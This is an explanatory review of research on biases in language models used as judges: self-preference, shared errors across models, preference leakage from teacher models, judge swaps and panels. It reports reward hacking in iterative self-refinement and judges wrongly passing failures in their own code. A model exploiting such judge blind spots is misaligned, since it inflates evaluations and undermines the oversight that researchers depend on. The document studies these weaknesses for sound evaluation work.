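*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that six small open models favoured their own wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model wrote them. Every judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient the judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would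 then accept roughly 70% to 90% of its own.

When the models solved the same problems again without seeing their earlier answers, they repeated the mistake, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79% of cases. They were therefore mostly making the same misjudgment again, which a bias towards their earlier answers can't explain.

Different models also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for marking others. This exaggerated the accuracy of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the marking model were counted as correct. It also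 underrated stronger models, because their right answers were counted as wrong on questions the marking model got wrong.

Accurate models agree often just by being right, so a measure of shared errors has to subtract that agreement. A simple version is:

**similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the models' probabilities.

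Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark 39 models' answers right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy (the remaining correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% right, compared with 41%). The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more accurate. They warn that these are correlations, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it worse.

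The problem matters in practice when a model checks its own work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) estimated, for 37 models, how much accuracy improves if a model keeps answering until a judge accepts. The improvement was smallest when a model judged itself and largest when the judge came from another model family. Shared errors may not be the only reason. Newer models often check their work while answering, as Qwen3 did in 96% of its outputs, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find.

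Disagreement with human labels doesn't always mean that models share a false belief. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of automated judge made correlated errors, even in their vendors' higher-tier versions. These errors could have come from shared training, overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters, and the data could not separate these explanations.

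### Training on the judge's answers

Developers often train a new model (the student) on answers that an older model (the teacher) wrote. If the teacher then serves as the judge, it may favour its student's answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this bias and tested it with three teachers: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 requests, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. The teachers then judged the students' answers against each other.

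The leakage score measures how much higher each teacher's win rate for its own student is than the average of both teachers' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than the average. The score is the mean of this percentage and the equivalent percentage for Gemini's student.

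With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. For GPT-4o and Gemini, it fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the teachers' own series, and to 2.8% when they were more distantly related models. Recognition is an unlikely explanation, because the teachers' accuracy at identifying their students' answers was close to chance. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teachers. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove those differences in style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Familiarity could be part of the cause here too, since a student learns to write text to which its teacher would assign a high probability.

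The score shows that two judges disagree but not which one is wrong, and the main experiment included no human ratings. A judge also doesn't always favour answers from other models in its family. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in several languages, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points but disfavoured those of an older GPT-4 by 7 points.

### What cancels when one model writes both answers?

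In the running example, one model writes a plain answer and a revised answer and then judges them, so having the same training as the judge gives neither answer an advantage. Adding examples to the prompt probably doesn't change this. When Li and colleagues showed the student four of a teacher's answers in its prompt instead of training on them, the leakage score was −2.7%.

A fixed bonus for authorship also cancels if the judge gives it to both answers equally often. A persona could disguise the writer, so that its answers get the bonus less often. Suppose the judge adds half a point whenever it recognises its own writing, and it recognises 70% of its plain answers but only 40% of those in the persona's voice. The average bonus is then 0.35 points for the plain answers and 0.20 for the persona's, which puts the persona 0.15 points behind. This is an inference from contests between models,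 but Mahbub and Feng reduced recognition by changing only two words.

The grading set-up could also make the bonus unequal. If the judge grades in the same conversation in which it wrote the revision, it can see that the revision is its own, while the plain answer may look like somebody else's. The label effect would then favour the revision. Grading both answers in a new conversation, with identical labels or none, avoids this. Seeing its own draft may have little effect on a judge in any case. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports that four models showed little or no extra reluctance to accept a correct change to a draft when they had written the draft themselves. However, a program had checked that the changes were correct, which is impossible for most advice or prose.

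The bias towards familiar text cancels out only if the judge assigns both answers the same probability, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. The model wrote its plain answer to the same question that the judge is given, but a persona's wording may be probable only given the persona's instructions, which the judge usually doesn't see. That would favour the plain answer. Self-revision may instead favour the revised answer, since the translation study by Tan and colleagues found that it moves text closer to the model's preferred wording. Both predictions are untested, but a researcher with access to the judge's probabilities could compare the perplexity of the two sets of answers.

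General preferences for length or layout don't cancel out either, because a response method can change both. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people chose it in 60.2%. Layout can have a much larger effect. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold text. Two people preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. A prompt that makes a model use more lists could therefore win without improving the content.

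Shared errors are the most serious problem because they can hide new mistakes that the method introduces. Suppose revision corrects 6 wrong answers out of 100 and makes 10 right ones wrong. The judge correctly prefers all 6 corrections, but it also prefers 8 of the 10 new wrong answers because it repeats the error that led the model to change them. Revision wins 14 comparisons and loses 2, although it lowered the number of right answers by four. The judge can still catch a slip that it wouldn't repeat, such as a miscopied number.

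Those figures are invented, and nobody has measured how often this happens in comparisons of response methods. The closest evidence comes from Mahbub and Feng, who had each judge rewrite the other model's answer in the judge's own words, so that both answers had the same style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. With no difference in style, the judges apparently chose the answer they agreed with, even when it was wrong.

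Repeated checking may not remove such mistakes. Jin and colleagues had models check and revise their answers over five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but had been accepted. The models corrected no more than 6%.

### When the method asks for what the judge rewards

Comparing response methods can also introduce a bias that comparing models does not. A method often tells the model what a good answer should contain. If the judge has the same standard for a good answer, it will reward answers for following those instructions, whether or not the instructions made them more useful.

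For example, suppose a prompt tells the model to mention alternatives, and 90% of its answers do so, compared with 30% of answers written without that instruction. The judge adds a full point for mentioning alternatives, but this is worth only 0.2 points to readers. The judge's scores then give the method an average gain of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points, while the gain to readers is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so 0.48 points of its lead are grading error. If alternatives were worth a full point to readers, the same lead would be a real improvement, so a match between the instructions and the judge's standard is not enough to prove bias.

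A researcher can create this overlap by copying phrases from the method's prompt into the grading instructions. Self-revision can create it without any copying, because the model that judges the revised answer has already criticised an earlier draft.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a related problem in evaluating search systems, called "circularity". A system that shares an automatic judge's rules of thumb can score higher without serving its users any better. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), on evaluating written reports, adds that this can happen by accident when the system and the judge use the same underlying model or similar prompts.

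Wataoka and colleagues suggest that when two answers are about equally good, an advanced model may favour the one that better fits its own policies. In their example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings before giving a list, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. As judges, the human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the simple list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. If they are right, a prompt telling GPT-4 to state its limitations first would raise the scores GPT-4 gives its own answers, even if readers found the statement unnecessary.

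Both that prediction and the size of the effect are inferences. A researcher could test the prediction by choosing an instruction that matches the judge's standard but that readers find useless, and seeing whether following it raises the score.

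## Do results change when a different judge grades the same answers?

When a model has judged its own answers, the simplest check is to have another model judge them too. In the running example, one model wrote 100 plain and 100 revised answers and graded them itself. In a judge swap, the researcher gives a second model the same answers, grading instructions and rubric, if there is one, then recalculates how far the revised answers lead the plain ones. Only the judge has changed, so any change in the lead comes from the grading.

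A judge's error gap is its error on the method's answers minus its error on the baseline's answers. The true difference between the methods is the same in both gradings, so it cancels out:

**change in the lead = second judge's error gap − first judge's error gap**

Suppose the first judge gives revision a 16-question lead and the second gives it a 4-question lead. At least one of them is biased, but switching judges doesn't show which. The true lead could be 16, 4 or something else. If both judges report 16, they are off by the same amount, which may not be zero. For example, two judges that favor long answers equally will both overrate a method that makes answers longer.

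A new judge may differ from the first in more than strictness. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of 14,882 gradings, found that a new judge can change the order of a ranking, and that when it does, no single rescaling of its scores restores the old order.

Even the same judge can give different verdicts on a second run. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeat the comparison unchanged. The outcome (win, tie or loss) differed on 21.2% of prompts, while the overall score moved by only about one point. A researcher should therefore rerun the original judge before switching to another, and should compare overall leads rather than single verdicts. The instructions should also stay the same, because the overall score fell by 4.09 points when Yorke asked the same judge for a verdict without reasoning and dropped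 several other instructions.

### An early test with revised essays

An early experiment related to swapping judges kept the same model and changed only what it could see. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay and commented on it, a second copy rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. Both copies used the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. Human annotators with humanities backgrounds then scored the drafts with that rubric, three annotators to a draft, without seeing any other version of the same essay.

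GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell by the last draft. The two sets of scores were close only on grammar, which kept improving. Pan and colleagues also had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 score each draft without the earlier drafts and comments. Its scores stayed close to the human ones. This judge was the same model as the writer, so using one model to write and judge isn't enough to explain the inflated scores.

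The shared conversation seems to have mattered more. Pan and colleagues let the writer and the judge each see either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number of rounds, there was a clear gap between the judge's scores and the human scores, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, but with only 23 essays in each setting, a real gap could have gone undetected. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the writer and the judge to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap than GPT-3.5, and the human scores for GPT-4's later drafts rose.

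Both models are old, but the result is still a good reason to grade revised answers in a new conversation. It also means that swapping judges can mislead if only the first judge saw the drafting, because the swap changes both the judge and what the judge has seen.

### One persona, four judges

The most informative recent study that swaps judges is *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026). Ji, Lee and colleagues collected real conversations in which a user had given a model a role, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and then a task. They wrote two versions of each request that differed only in whether they mentioned the role. Eight models answered both versions, and a simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns.

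A model wrote three to seven yes-or-no questions for each quality under test, working from the version of the request without the role and before seeing any answers. The judge applied the same questions to both answers. The share of questions an answer passed became a score from 1 to 5:

**score = 1 + 4 × share of questions passed**

A gain of 0.4 points therefore means that the answers passed 10 percentage points more of the questions.

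Qwen3.5-397B, a large Alibaba model, was one of the eight generators, and it also played the user and served as the main judge. To check whether this had distorted the results, Ji and colleagues took 200 pairs of its answers and had three other models grade them with the same questions. The table shows the persona's average gain or loss under each judge:

| Quality | Qwen3.5-397B (the generator) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
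|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural fidelity (complete, usable output) | +0.49 | +0.63 | +0.60 | +0.52 |
| Expert depth | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.05 |
| Domain correctness | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Task consistency across turns | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.40 |
| Non-fabrication (no unsupported specifics) | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.20 |

The persona raised procedural fidelity scores under all four judges, with the smallest gain when the model that generated the answers also graded them. It also raised expert depth scores under all four, but the gain under Claude was a seventh of that under Qwen. For domain correctness and task consistency, the persona raised scores under Qwen and Gemini and lowered them under GPT-5.4 and Claude.

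The reversal on task consistency is better supported than the one on domain correctness. Based on how much scores varied in the full benchmark, an average over 200 pairs has a margin of error of roughly 0.16 points for domain correctness and 0.12 for task consistency. None of the four domain correctness results is therefore clearly different from zero. On task consistency, the losses under GPT-5.4 and Claude are far too large to be due to chance, but the small gains under Qwen and Gemini could be. These margins are approximate because they come from Qwen's scores, and the other judges' scores may vary more or less.

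Self-preference may have added to Qwen's scores, but it can't fully explain the split. Qwen wrote both answers in every pair, so self-preference would affect the comparison only if Qwen favoured its own persona answers more than its own plain ones. Qwen's results should then differ from every other judge's, but they are almost the same as Gemini's on both qualities, and Gemini wrote none of the answers.

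Qwen and Gemini may instead miss the same errors, or the judges may apply different standards. Different standards are especially likely for task consistency, where the study's human annotators also disagreed about how strictly a model must keep to what it said in earlier turns. Qwen's verdict on task consistency also depended on the form of grading. When it compared the two versions directly, it preferred the persona's in only 49.6% of comparisons. A two-to-two split between judges can't settle the question, and Ji and colleagues treat the gains in domain correctness and task consistency as specific to their main judge.

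Qwen, the generator, looks most like a biased judge on non-fabrication, which measures whether an answer avoids unsupported details such as invented citations or statistics. All four judges found that the persona made answers slightly worse on this quality, but the loss was ten times as large under Claude as under Qwen. Qwen may have been too easy on its own persona's inventions, but leniency toward all answers would produce the same pattern. In the full benchmark, Qwen gave both its plain and persona answers almost 4.8 out of 5 for non-fabrication, so its scores had little room to show a difference.

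The swap is better evidence of the effects' direction than of their size. With the same generator and judge, the persona raised expert depth scores by 0.96 points and domain correctness scores by 0.45 in the full benchmark, but by only 0.35 and 0.08 in the 200 pairs, so the pairs were not typical of the full benchmark.

### What the other checks add

The persona made answers longer, and all four judges may favour longer answers. Swapping judges can't reveal a preference they all share, so Ji and colleagues also controlled for length in the answers of the four Qwen models. Among pairs of similar length, the gain fell from 0.97 to 0.46 points in expert depth and from 0.69 to 0.23 in procedural fidelity. A regression that adjusted for length gave similar gains of 0.36 and 0.21. The small loss in non-fabrication disappeared.

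Whether to subtract the effect of length depends on why the longer answers scored higher. Ji and colleagues call length a mediator, a step through which the persona produces its effect. In one of their examples, the request was for a program to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. The plain answer described a generic method. When the request included the words "as a data scientist", the model also warned that the usual fluid treatment for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. Because that warning made the answer longer, subtracting the effect of length would also subtract some of the warning's value. But if the judge simply rewards length, the adjustment removes a bias. The adjusted gains of 0.36 and 0.21 are therefore cautious estimates that may be too low, and they still depend on Qwen's grading.

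Three human annotators checked Qwen's marking by grading 100 pairs with the same questions, without knowing which answer came from the persona. Their agreement with Qwen, corrected for chance, was 0.69, 0.60 and 0.70, about the same as their agreement with each other (0.62). Agreement with Qwen was high for expert depth and procedural fidelity and lower for task consistency and non-fabrication.

That result supports Qwen's marking in general, but it doesn't directly test the comparison between methods. As in the 58-to-42 example, a judge can agree well with people and still make more mistakes in one method's favour. Ji and colleagues report how often the annotators agreed with Qwen, but not the size of the persona's advantage in the annotators' own scores. The annotators also agreed well with Qwen on domain correctness, where GPT-5.4 and Claude gave the opposite result. That agreement doesn't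 show that Qwen was right, because non-experts can miss the same errors as the judge.

The clearest result in the study came from constraints that a program could check without a judge, such as a fixed number of sentences or a ban on certain words. Each request included one to three of them. With the persona, all eight models followed these constraints less often, with drops ranging from 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (74.9% to 58.0%) to 30 for Llama-3.3-70B (89.0% to 58.9%). Longer answers don't explain the decline. The persona cut the odds of meeting a constraint by about 88%, and adjusting for length changed that figure by less than one percentage point.

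One request asked for a search pattern to find mentions of a "13th month" salary in German text, and banned commas from the response. The plain answer was just the pattern. As "an analyst", the model added explanations that contained four commas. Some readers might find the explanations useful, but the program counts even one comma as a failure. The judges had instructions in the rubric to ignore such constraints, so changing the judge would not have revealed this failure.

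### When a swap changes little

Some comparisons barely change when a different judge grades the answers, even when the original setup looks highly circular. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes PDO, a program that searches for the best wording of a prompt. PDO has a judge compare the answers that two prompts produce, then keeps the winning prompts and creates variations on them. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the prompts, judged these comparisons and gave the final scores. PDO kept only prompts whose answers Llama preferred, so Llama's final scores could easily have exaggerated PDO's success.

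To test this, Wu and colleagues took ten prompts from PDO and ten from SPO, a rival method. They saved the answers to one type of question from a collection called MS MARCO and had four other models score them from 1 to 5:

| Judge | PDO | SPO | PDO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (original) | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
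| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

PDO led under every judge, and its lead was slightly larger under two of the new judges than under Llama. Under Claude 4.5 Sonnet, however, the lead was half what it was under Llama, so the ranking of the two methods is more certain than the size of PDO's lead. In a small blinded check, ten students compared PDO and SPO answers on 20 questions where Llama had scored one higher. On average, 87% of them preferred the answer Llama had scored higher.

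The judge swap in *User as Code* (Li, 2026) was much larger. Li compared seven ways of giving an assistant access to its past conversations with a user, including Li's own system, which stores facts about the user as program code. Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions for all seven and marked each answer right or wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 then marked all 7,700 answers again.

Gemini and Claude ranked the systems in the same order on both tests. On LOCOMO, a set of questions about long conversations, Claude scored every system 2 to 6 points lower than Gemini did. Li's system led MemMachine, its closest competitor among the memory systems, by 6.1 points with Gemini as judge and 7.5 with Claude.

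In both studies, the judges had a reference answer to compare with each response. Deciding whether an answer matches a known date leaves less room for a judge's preferences than deciding whether a conversation is consistent. This probably explains much of the contrast with the persona study, although the studies also differ in other ways. Most comparisons of response methods on advice or prose have no reference answer, so they more closely resemble the persona study.

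Changing the judge can also change the result because the new judge is more accurate. Wu and colleagues could measure the judges' accuracy on problems about geometric shapes because the correct answers were known. When two prompts led to different answers, Llama-3.3-70B chose the correct one 59% of the time, not much better than guessing, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose it 87% of the time. After they used Claude to judge the duels, PDO found better prompts for these problems and overtook SPO.

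A newer or larger judge is not always better, though. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a reliable gain over the previous model. Stronger judges were less swayed by answer order and length but were still biased.

### Does the effect of a swap depend on the author?

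If a method's gain is smaller under a new judge, the first judge may have favoured its own model's answers, or it may have overrated the method regardless of which model used it. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to test the method on a second model too and compare how much the gain changes for each model when the judge changes.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) used this design to check its judge. The benchmark gives a model six facts about something like an insurance plan and asks for a summary, with or without a goal such as increasing enrolment. A judge scores each sentence +1 if its wording favours the goal, −1 if it works against the goal and 0 if it is neutral. For example, describing the maximum yearly cost as "just $8,900" favours the goal. The framing effect is the average score with the goal minus the average without it, so a higher number means the writing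 is more slanted towards the goal.

Their main judge was Qwen3-8B, which was also one of the models under test. They therefore had Llama-3.1-70B judge 5,129 statements by Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B again:

| Author | Framing effect, Qwen as judge | Framing effect, Llama as judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.294 | +0.109 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.234 | 0.315 | +0.081 |

Replacing the Qwen judge with the Llama judge made both models' answers look more slanted. Qwen's effect rose by more than half, and Llama's rose by nearly the same amount. The difference between the two increases was 0.029 (calculated before rounding), with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.096. Most of the change therefore came from the Llama judge rating answers as more slanted whichever model wrote them, rather than from the Qwen judge having favored its own model's answers.

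Giannouris and colleagues correctly conclude that they found no evidence of favouritism, but their result doesn't rule it out. If each judge went easier on slanted writing from its own family, the difference would be positive, as it is here. The interval extends to 0.096, about half the size of Qwen's original framing effect. Each judge is also related to one of the models that did the writing, so the difference combines any favouritism from both judges. A third judge from an unrelated family would help to separate the two.

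The same test works for self-revision. Suppose models A and B each write plain and revised answers, and each judges both sets. On A's answers, revision gains 0.6 points with A as the judge and 0.4 with B. On B's answers, it gains 0.5 with A and 0.3 with B. Replacing A with B lowers the gain by 0.2 in both cases, so A's scores favor revision more than B's do, regardless of which model wrote the answers. If revision had gained 0.3 on B's answers under both judges, changing the judge would have affected only the gain on A's answers, which would point to a bias connected with authorship.

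### Is a panel of judges better than one?

A researcher can also use several judges and take a majority vote or an average. This works well if the judges make independent mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, nine independent judges that are each right 68% of the time would reach the right majority verdict about 88% of the time. But Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes.

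Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this reduces the value of a panel. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 pairs of sentences was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how strongly the judges' errors were correlated and converted the result into a number of independent votes:

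**effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

A panel of *k* judges is equal to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes, where *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if *r* is 0 and as one vote if *r* is 1. Kohli measured *r* at 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

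The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were correct 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of this accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Some of these items are ambiguous, so a verdict counted as wrong can be a reasonable minority reading. Kohli allowed for this by comparing items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, and most of the shortfall remained.

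A panel is still useful when nobody knows which judge is best. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the main test, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a randomly picked judge would on average. Kohli's findings don't contradict those of Verga and colleagues, who proposed such panels in 2024 and compared them with the average judge rather than the best one.

Agreement between judges is harder to interpret without reference labels. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where users had already voted. The answers came from nine models, so a ranking puts 36 pairs of models in order. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the voters' order on 34 of those pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each matched it on 30, and GPT-6 Luna matched it on 21, compared with an average of 18 for a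 random order. A majority vote of all five judges matched it on 32, fewer than either of the best two judges.

Han and Kim then tested how far a researcher could trust a conclusion confirmed by a judge from another company, using 23 pairs of models between which the voters had a clear preference. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the voters' favourite in 22 pairs and were wrong about the same one, so checking one against the other added nothing. Luna found a statistically significant winner in 14 pairs and was right in seven. When Haiku and Luna had to agree, seven of their eight shared conclusions were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Haiku helped only by filtering out Luna's mistakes. Without the human votes, a researcher couldn't tell whether a second judge was filtering out mistakes or adding nothing.

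Unanimity among the judges was also weak evidence about individual answers. Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna all disagreed with the user on 15.8% of the pairs for which each of them chose a winner, compared with an expected 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. The judges could share a bias, or some users could have made odd choices that any good judge would disagree with. Han and Kim could not separate these explanations because each pair had only one vote. Agreement with voters also doesn't prove that a judge is right, because voters have their own biases.

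When comparing response methods, the main danger is a bias that all the judges share. Suppose revision makes answers longer but no better, and five judges report gains of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 points. Each gain combines a shared bias of 0.3 towards longer answers with the judge's individual bias. Averaging cancels the individual biases but leaves the 0.3, and adding more judges would only make that wrong figure look more certain. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which tested judges on Indian languages, found the same problem in real panels. Averaging the judges moved the result towards what the models had in common, which was not always what people preferred.

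Disagreement within a panel is more informative than agreement because it shows that at least one judge is wrong or is applying a different standard. Averaging the results hides that disagreement. In the persona study, the four judges' results for domain correctness average −0.03, which looks like no effect. For task consistency they average about −0.16, a modest loss that does not appear in any single judge's results. Listing each judge's results separately, as Ji and colleagues did, shows readers which conclusions depend on the choice of judge.

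## Do criteria fixed in advance remove the bias?

In the persona study by Ji and colleagues, a model wrote the grading questions before seeing any answers, yet the four judges still split two to two on whether the persona made answers more consistent.

Criteria written in advance stop a researcher from picking whichever standard makes the new method win after seeing the results. A judge can still misapply those criteria, for example by overlooking a fault in its own answer.

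### Choosing the standard after seeing the results

Suppose self-revision makes no real difference, and a researcher compares revised and plain answers on five qualities (accuracy, depth, clarity, warmth and brevity). On each quality, chance alone gives revision a statistically significant lead about 2.5% of the time. If the five results are independent, the chance of a significant lead on at least one is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. With 20 qualities it is about 40%. A researcher who reports only the quality on which revision won can publish a false result even if the judge never makes a mistake. Naming one main quality beforehand brings the risk back to 2.5%.

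The researcher also has to fix the weights in advance. Suppose revision gains 0.6 points in depth and loses 0.4 in brevity. With equal weights, it scores 0.1 points higher overall, but if brevity counts for 70% of the total, it scores 0.1 points lower.

### Misapplying the standard to one's own answers

Pombal and colleagues tested whether judges favour themselves even when the criteria leave no room for taste. Twelve models wrote answers, and each then marked all twelve models' answers against a rubric. The researchers counted wrong passes, in which a judge marked a criterion as met although the answer had failed it. They then calculated a ratio for each judge:

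**self-preference ratio = rate of wrong passes on its own answers / average rate of wrong passes on unrelated models' answers**

Both rates cover only the criteria that the answers really failed. If a judge wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient with both.

Two of the three benchmarks had criteria that a program could check. IFEval has 541 requests with instructions such as not to use commas. LiveCodeBench supplied 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, and the judge had to decide whether each solution passed each test.

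On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly so. Strong models failed few of these instructions, which makes their ratios very uncertain. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47, for instance, rests on seven wrong passes among 32 failures. The programming results are firmer, with eight of the 12 judges clearly favouring their own code. These six show the range:

| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong passes, own code | Wrong passes, unrelated models' code | Ratio |
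|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

### How can a judge be 97% accurate and have a ratio of 20?

GPT-5's code passed about 94% of the tests, leaving only 337 failures, of which GPT-5 overlooked 128. These errors are about 0.2% of the roughly 70,000 verdicts that GPT-5 gave on all twelve models' code, so they barely affect its accuracy. The ratio is large mainly because GPT-5 almost never overlooked a failure in unrelated models' code.

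A judge with a small ratio can inflate its own score more than a judge with a large one. GPT-5, with a ratio of 20, wrongly passed 128 of its own failures. At the 1.9% rate it showed for unrelated models, it would have passed about 6, and the extra 122 add about 2 points out of 100 to its score. Llama 4 Maverick, with a ratio of 1.3, wrongly passed 1,629 of its own 2,095 failures. At its rate for unrelated models, it would have passed about 1,213, and the extra 416 add about 7 points, more than three times GPT-5's inflation.

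When one model answers using two response methods and then grades both sets of answers, every failure it grades is its own. Overlooking 38% of those failures under both methods would make a real gain look smaller. A false gain would appear only if the rate of wrong passes differed between the methods.

This could happen through length. When Pombal and colleagues sorted the programs each judge had written by length, the average ratio was 0.9 for the shortest quarter and 5.3 for the longest. On medical answers, the ratio rose only from 0.96 to 1.10. A method that makes code longer might therefore receive extra wrong passes when the same model writes and judges the code, although nobody has tested this by comparing methods.

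### Criteria that need judgement

The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people. No program can check most of these criteria, so the reference labels came from a majority vote of five models from different families. Six of the 12 judges were clearly more likely to wrongly pass their own failures than those of unrelated models, and four were clearly less likely to.

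To express this in points, Pombal and colleagues subtracted the reference score from the score a judge gave each model. They then subtracted the judge's average deviation across all 12 models to remove its general leniency. GPT-5's bias towards itself was 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B's was almost 11. A 4.6-point bonus could change the winner between two closely matched models or methods, but it would not have done so here, because GPT-5's reference score was 71 and the next best model's was 63.

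The two Llama judges showed no such bias. Their ratios were 0.71 and 0.80, so they graded their own failures more strictly than other models'. One of them, Llama 4 Scout, scored itself 2.6 points higher than its usual leniency would predict. But five judges from other families were even more lenient toward Scout, which suggests that something in its answers raised its scores with many judges.

The reference labels make some of the bias look smaller than it is, because most of the judges were either on the panel that produced the labels or from the same model family as a panel member. GPT-oss-120B was on the panel, and its ratio was 1.00. When the researchers rebuilt the panel without models from its family, its ratio rose to 1.26, and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

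Some criteria were more exposed than others. The researchers fitted a regression to about 212,000 verdicts to see where a judge's leniency grew most when the answer was its own. Compared with criteria that had no topic label, the extra increase in the odds of a wrong pass was:

- 6.5 times for the topic of communication
- 2.2 times for emergency referrals
- 2.1 times for global health
- 1.5 times for complex responses

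The communication figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 38, so its direction is much more certain than its size. Criteria that describe a fault, such as being too wordy, were also slightly more exposed to the bias (1.08 times). The kind of quality being assessed made no clear difference. Criteria about completeness or following instructions were about as exposed as criteria about accuracy, so a researcher can't assume that factual criteria are safe.

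### Are a strong model's mistakes just harder to see?

A good programmer's bugs tend to be subtle, so GPT-5 may miss its own failures simply because they are hard to spot. The data partly support this. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in programs that the 12 judges as a group found hard to grade, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B.

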